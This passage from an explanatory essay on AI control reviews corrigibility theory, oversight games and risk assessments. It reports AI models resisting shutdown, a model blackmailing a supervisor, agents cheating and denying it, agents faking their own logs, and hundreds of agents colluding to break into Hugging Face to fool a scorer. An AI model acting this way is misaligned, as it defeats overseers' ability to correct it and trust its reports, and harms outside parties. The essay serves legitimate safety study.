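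The simplest design gives the system its normal score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose it expects to score 10 from its normal work. If shutting down scores 4, the system gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down scores 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A shutdown score of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the system's expected score changes. If it came to expect 50 from its normal work, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

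Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the shutdown score to match the system's prospects. Let U_N be the normal score, U_S the score for shutting down properly, and a the system's first action. If someone presses the button, the system receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The correction pays the system what it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button, and takes away what it expects to earn from shutting down. Its expected total is then the same either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its normal score, however little, merely to make a press more or less likely.

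The same proof reveals a flaw in how the system treats what it builds. If it writes software to run heavy machinery, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown button. Making the machinery ignore the button lowers the value the system expects from shutting down, but the correction makes up the difference. People could switch off the original system while everything it had built kept running.

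Another flaw arises because the system plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the correction makes the system expect 10 after a press too. Building the arm therefore scores twice as much as watching. Such a system gains by arranging its own shutdown whenever things go badly, and if it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage so that people would press it.

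Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might remove the incentive to build the arm, but that the problem with the machinery is more fundamental. They also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because a system that still gains by deceiving its programmers would search for a kind of deception that the penalties didn't cover. They compare the penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They concluded in 2015 that the problem was wide open.

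### Thornley's theorem and his way out

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that the difficulty extends beyond one scoring formula. In Thorstad's account of the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Five of the theorem's six assumptions are standard or nearly standard requirements of rational choice, for example that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The sixth is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

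Even a slight preference against the button being pressed can give an agent a reason to interfere. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 5 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does, and the chance of a press is one half. Its expected utility is 4.5 if it doesn't interfere. If it can cut the chance of a press to one in ten without lowering either payoff, its expected utility rises to 4.9.

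Thorstad's main objection is that nobody in this story has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running in general but to stop when asked. The request also gives it information, since people who urgently ask it to stop have probably seen some danger. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so the sixth assumption fails.

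This shows that the theorem covers only some agents. But the reply depends on the agent caring what people want, and people most need an off switch when training has failed to make it care. Thorstad thinks there is a large gap between imperfect training and an agent so indifferent to people that it would cause an existential catastrophe even after they begged it to stop. That is reasonable, but people can lose control of an agent without a catastrophe on that scale. An agent that hid from its operators to finish a profitable task would be resisting correction, even if it would have stopped to save humanity.

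Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. This differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs would take whichever one offered an extra £10, but someone who cannot rank a career in medicine against one in music would still be unable to rank them if one offered £10 more. An agent that cannot rank a short run against a long one has no reason to give anything up to get a longer run by interfering with its off switch. It still prefers some runs to others of the same length, so it can do useful work.

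In 2026 work that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea by training agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where reaching a button made the game last longer. The training rewarded an agent for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it had, but gave it no lasting advantage for choosing one game length over another. The agents learned to collect nearly the maximum for each length and to choose between the lengths almost at random.

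Thorstad objects that the training makes the agent less useful. In one example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. The trained agent still picks the short game about half the time, and would do so however many coins the long game offered. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss. Part of the loss is unavoidable if the agent is to accept shutdown, because an agent that would prolong its run for enough coins could also resist shutdown for a large enough reward.

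*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a further objection to Thornley's approach. When such an agent plans for a long run, it acts as though that run were certain, even if it could happen only if a shutdown command failed. The agent could therefore put effort into preparing for the very unlikely event that people lose the ability to stop it.

### Newer proofs

Several recent papers claim to satisfy most or all of the 2015 requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts shutdown. The converted goal gives the system no reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, and an extension of the method covers any new agents the system creates. Unlike the off-switch game, the method does not require the original goal to be good.

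Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a system several separately learned scores instead of one. In a single round of the off-switch game with hidden information, the system provably meets the safety requirements exactly. The guarantee is weaker over longer periods and for systems that create copies of themselves. In those cases, the probability of violating any requirement stays below a calculable limit if training reproduces each score to within a small error and the system plans nearly perfectly. The proof assumes that the system has learned the right scores, so a developer would have to establish by testing that training produces such a system.

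*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a system that is safe to switch off needs uncertainty about what people want, as in the off-switch game, and gaps in its preferences, as Thornley proposed. According to the paper, the system also needs some values that outrank others absolutely, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for disobeying a shutdown command.

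A more unusual proposal is to make shutdown the system's own goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue that such a system would work as a tripwire, because it would use any way of escaping human control to switch itself off rather than to harm anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that a system with this goal might threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this danger is less serious than it looks, since a system with access to its own off button could press it.

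*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sets out the conditions under which an off button could warn developers before they create a dangerous system. Developers place the button outside an inner sandbox, so that only a system able to break out can reach it. They must have anticipated every dangerous ability when they built the sandbox. Abilities must also grow gradually enough that developers test a system able to break out before they create a dangerous one. That system must then break out and press the button. Even then, developers avoid creating a dangerous system only if they stop building stronger ones after the warning, and the paper notes that they might not.

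## Experiments on supervising stronger systems and on shutdown

A system that accepts every correction is still uncontrollable if nobody can tell when to correct it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that people would not be able to tell when to correct a superintelligence. His *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five requirements for meaningful control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

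Aguirre argues that people trying to control a superintelligent system would face an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, so they would lose no matter what restrictions they started with. This assumes that the system resists, and theorists disagree about how likely that is. Aguirre also argues that people could not control even a perfectly aligned system, or could do so only in name, because of the difference in speed and complexity. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and hold far more in mind at once. At 200 times human speed, a system would do 1,600 hours of work, or forty working weeks, while its supervisor slept for eight hours. The supervisor could make the system wait for approval of every decision, but would then lose most of the benefit of its speed. Reading a summary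 would be quicker, but the system would probably have to write it, and nobody could check it against forty weeks of work in the eight hours before the system finished another forty.

The argument is weaker where checking work is much easier than doing it. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. People can also use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which removes the difference in speed. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker supervisors, human or AI, judge the work of stronger systems.

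### Games between overseers and stronger systems

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how an overseer's chances of success change as the system it watches becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side is the overseer and the other tries to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer judges who is right. In Backdoor Code, a model adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the overseer checks the program for anything suspicious. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the monitor trying to stop it, and a third narrates and decides whether the escape succeeded.

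The researchers compared the players using Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and its opponent has rating E_H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

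Each model had a rating for general ability and separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. That gap alone does not determine the overseer's chances in a particular game, because general ability may help one side more than the other, or stop helping. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is much more capable in other ways.

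A developer could also try to cross a large capability gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Suppose the rules of a game favour the overseer by 600 points when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. An overseer facing a system 1,000 points more capable is then 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four models in between, spaced 200 points apart, there are five contests, and the overseer is 400 points ahead in each. The chance that the overseers win all five is (10/11)^5, or 62%.

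If the rules favour neither side, adding steps lowers the overseer's chance of success. An overseer 400 points behind wins a single contest 9% of the time, but if the gap is split into two contests of 200 points each, the overseer wins both only 6% of the time.

Engels and colleagues fitted lines to each game's results. They then estimated the chance that oversight with the best number of steps would succeed on a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

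| Game | Side that gained more from general ability | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, which makes that result less impressive. The other three results are low, but not always because stronger models were better at deception. In Wargames, stronger models escaped about as often as weaker ones, so greater skill explains little of the overseers' poor results. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, but they were no better than weaker models at hiding the working flaws.

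These percentages are poor forecasts of how well people could supervise a superintelligence. The models tried to defeat their overseers because the researchers told them to, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. They tested only single contests and calculated the chances for longer chains by treating the contests as independent. If all the overseers shared a blind spot, one trick could defeat the whole chain. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But real supervisors can also repeat a test, restrict what a system can reach, and take other steps that the games leave out.

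The experiments give developers a reason to look for forms of supervision in which ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. They are also evidence that a given gap in ability does not always have the same effect on control.

Even a high chance of success may not be enough if developers need to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of systems brings a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below half after seven generations. At 1% per generation, this takes 69 generations. If a new generation arrived every six months, these periods would be three and a half years and about 35 years, and recursive self-improvement could shorten both.

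Nested oversight also depends on AI overseers reporting honestly on other AI systems. Fortune (2026) described University of California experiments in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, a behavior the researchers call peer preservation. One explanation they offer is that the models learned from human writing to protect others, as people tend to do. An overseer that shielded the system it was overseeing would be worse than having no overseer, and adding more overseers of the same kind might not help.

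### Shutdown experiments

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would resist being shut down. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

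Those models had instructions to solve the problems but none to accept shutdown. When Schlatter's team told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), investigated why models resist in this test. In their version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so shutting down early meant failing the task. They ran each variation 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

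- With no instruction about shutdown, the model complied at once in 7% of runs.
- With advance notice that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply, it did so in 84%.
- When the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it did so in 100%.
- It still complied in 100% when the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

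Gemini's 7% compliance rate counts only immediate compliance. Unlike Palisade, Rajamanoharan and Nanda treated any other response as a failure, including an attempt to save work first, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs. When the shutdown order came after a model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time, even with the original instructions.

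Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish their task, not to survive. Palisade's researchers largely agree. Some of the models may not have believed the shutdown was real. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its written reasoning included the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle.

Critics replied that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that, like Russell's coffee robot, it needs no survival instinct to do so. They argued that clear instructions outweigh the model's reason to resist but don't remove it, and that developers can't write an instruction for every conflict that might arise. This is a fair objection to treating the problem as solved. But the experiments also show that these models give a lot of weight to what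 people tell them, and the theoretical case for resistance is strongest for a system that ignores people's wishes.

Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified, and that a single task is a weak basis for general conclusions. Compliance on one task is also weak evidence that a model will comply in other situations. If a model never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million shutdown orders. Rajamanoharan and Nanda themselves warn that resistance might reappear in a modified test. A far more capable system might also comply because it recognised the test, and its compliance would then be weak evidence of what it would do when the stakes were real.

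### Training models to behave better

Anthropic staff tested a model that could resist shutdown only by doing something harmful. Thorstad recounts that they gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails that let it infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic worked to correct this behaviour. They think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They believe that when the model had to act for itself in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned in its first stage of training from stories about AI. In one version of the tests, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had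 a name other than Claude.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of runs. They then trained the model in several ways and measured the rate again.

Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement with about 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) instead of 85 million by training on conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice.

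The advice conversations matter because they are so unlike the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone there. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have learned to pass the test without learning to behave well more generally. Training a model on a test can therefore stop the test from revealing a problem while leaving much of the problem in place.

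Training on other kinds of text also helped. In one experiment, Anthropic used documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, together with stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

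This is good evidence that developers can influence what a model does in situations they did not train it on. It supports Thorstad's objection to arguments that treat a trained model's goals in new situations as random. But Anthropic designed both the training and the tests, and the tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour its researchers thought of. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic, and that their methods may work less well on more capable models. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

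### How often models cheat

Cheating weakens control because it gives supervisors false information. If an agent tampers with a test so that a faulty program passes, its developers have no reason to correct it. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), by the AI safety and security testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the rates of 20 models over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

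| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, and it exists even among models from one company. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. The results do not show which differences in training are responsible. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones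 to AI developers.

A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may not last as tasks get harder. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offer tempting shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. This makes it hard to predict a superintelligence's conduct from current rates, because people would want to use it on problems that nobody has been able to solve. But the paper also reports that simple changes to the test environment removed 88% of the cheating without making the models less successful at their tasks.

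Telling models not to cheat is less effective than telling them to accept shutdown was in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four cheat more often. These rates are much higher than those of the best models in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that cheating rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

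Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators caught these models by other means, but published rates can include only the cheating that somebody detects. If a system is far more capable than its evaluators, a rate near zero could mean that it was honest or had learned to cheat without being noticed.

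## Incidents and outside assessments of current systems

In July 2026, AI agents trying to cheat on a test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI. The agreed terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and everything that happened after 13 July.

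### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent received a target program and one specified flaw to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent was told that any other route would count as a failure. But the test's makers had unintentionally made an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible, because the specified flaw could not be used to break in.

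OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack that followed ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual cybersecurity filters.

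The agents soon worked out how to produce their flags without using the specified flaw. They held off submitting them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not running that check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting its flag. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check. One of them became an organiser and sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board.

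The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. They got into its servers on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the findings, quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious.

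This is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Nobody had given the agents a goal of breaking into companies, but access to more computers was useful for getting a high score. The theory also predicts that agents will protect themselves, which fits less well, since some agents wrecked their own runs to gain information for the rest. Many of these had little to lose, though, because the agents that recruited them looked for ones that had nearly used up their budget or thought they had already forfeited their score.

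Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the agents had copied private database records and private code. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* adds that they had used four accounts at four other online services. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it replaced the affected credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

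### A near miss or a lapse in security

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that more capable agents with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also argues that the failure was not OpenAI's alone, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

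Others put more weight on the system around the models. On this view, OpenAI gave capable hacking agents impossible tasks, weak isolation and no effective supervision, all of which better engineering can fix. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, but denies that this amounts to a rogue AI and distinguishes what the models did from what the system permitted. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

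METR's timeline supports much of this second reading, but it also shows how hard the engineering was. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June and were already using the system to leave one another messages when their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, replaced the system with a fresh copy and allowed the experiments to restart on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were using the copy to communicate. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July.

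OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents at any point, but for several days they lacked the knowledge that control also requires. People regaining control does not fully explain how the incident ended, because the largest drop in activity came from a mass stoppage that METR cannot trace to anyone's decision.

Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is a judgement, and his essay includes no calculation to support it. His conditional claim is much harder to dispute, because models that behaved the same way with more skill would plainly do more harm. It is unclear whether more capable models would be equally misaligned. Some of the newest models cheat far less than others in Gray Swan's tests, and Kutasov and colleagues found training that improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But Lindsey (2026) warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" in *Interpretability team priorities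 update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings.

Anthropic has had the same argument about its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection live. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained these incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from the letter. The excuse is stronger here than in OpenAI's case, because a model that attacks a target it believes is simulated is doing its assigned task, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond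 theirs.

### AI investigators

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and no group of people could have read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. This use of scalable oversight under real conditions worked only in part. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved.

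METR noticed no deliberate lying by its AI analysts, but is not confident that it would have detected any. It also could not fully trust the transcripts, because at least 20% of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions and at least 96 transcripts contain faked entries. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, and in the cases it examined, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. More skilful forgeries, including any meant to fool people, would have been harder to find.

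### Low risk because of limited abilities

A month before the attack, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents used inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge, and might have a motive to do so. In August, Anthropic published its own assessment of the danger from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

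Anthropic supports that rating in its *Risk Report* (2026) by arguing that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that would show itself in most situations. It adds that safeguards might prevent a catastrophe if a model tried to cause one. Anthropic is least sure of the safeguards in the worst case, when misalignment is both hidden and pervasive, and calls them only "somewhat likely" to work against it.

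In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They give much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

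A model might pose little risk because its safeguards are strong, because it was trained to behave well, or because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm. The last reason is the least durable, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. If METR is right, Anthropic could not apply its July conclusion to a much more capable model, even one with the same training and safeguards.

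The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company to judge it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Such ties would be more likely to make a reviewer lenient than harsh, so they cast more doubt on METR's agreement that the risk was low than on its criticisms.

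### How fast capabilities are growing

METR then studied how long AI systems' capabilities might remain limited. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are improving than they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

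The main measure is an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that more complex real-world work may show a different pattern.

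METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already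 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the coming year. How much more is possible depends on which parts of research AI takes over. Suppose coding takes half the time on a project, and planning and running experiments takes the rest. If AI halves the coding time, the project goes 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. A company whose AI also chose and ran the experiments could gain much more.

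The speed of AI progress matters to control because finding and fixing problems takes time. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August. If its models were improving at twice the old pace, they made about fourteen months' worth of progress at the old pace in those seven months. Any lessons drawn in August were therefore about a model that the company had long since surpassed. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. AI can also speed up safety work, as it did for METR's investigators, but their experience shows that faster analysis is not always reliable.

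### Monitoring what a model does not write down

METR's investigators could study the agents' motives because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. OpenAI's plan after the attack includes more automatic monitoring of such reasoning. Lindsey expects such monitoring to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

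The alternative is to inspect activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey's interpretability team once aimed to fully explain how these numbers produce a model's behaviour. That has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Tools that translate activations into ordinary sentences are among the more promising results, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production.

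In December 2026, the team judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are hard to check because a translation can read smoothly and still be wrong, and nobody has a separate account of what the model was computing. They can still be valuable as a second line. If one monitor misses 20% of sabotage attempts and another misses 30%, the two together miss only 6%, provided their failures are unrelated, but the second monitor adds little if both tend to miss the same attempts.

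### From past incidents to future systems

The July 2026 incident showed that hundreds of agents can organise themselves against their instructions outside a staged experiment, which a sceptic could have doubted before then.

Incidents are much less useful for estimating how often such things happen. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity, which puts the rate below one in a hundred million. But the search could count only what its automatic scans recognised, and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system, so the rate is a poor guide to what a model would do if it had one. More than nine in ten of the OpenAI agents that were on the message board before the attack joined in, but that was a single episode in which the agents influenced one another.

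Past recoveries are also a poor guide to whether people could regain control next time. People can investigate an incident at leisure only if they have regained control, so every incident on record would be a recovery until the first permanent loss. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The evidence from July can't show whether that is true, because it depends on whether people can still shut out the next system that behaves this way.

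## What researchers and developers' staff believe about control

Until somebody builds a system more capable than the agents of July 2026, researchers can only judge whether people could still shut it out. They often give their judgement as a probability of disaster, nicknamed p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean human extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99% or more. People might lose control of a system and survive, so none of these figures is the probability that somebody will build an uncontrollable system.

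### Surveys of AI researchers

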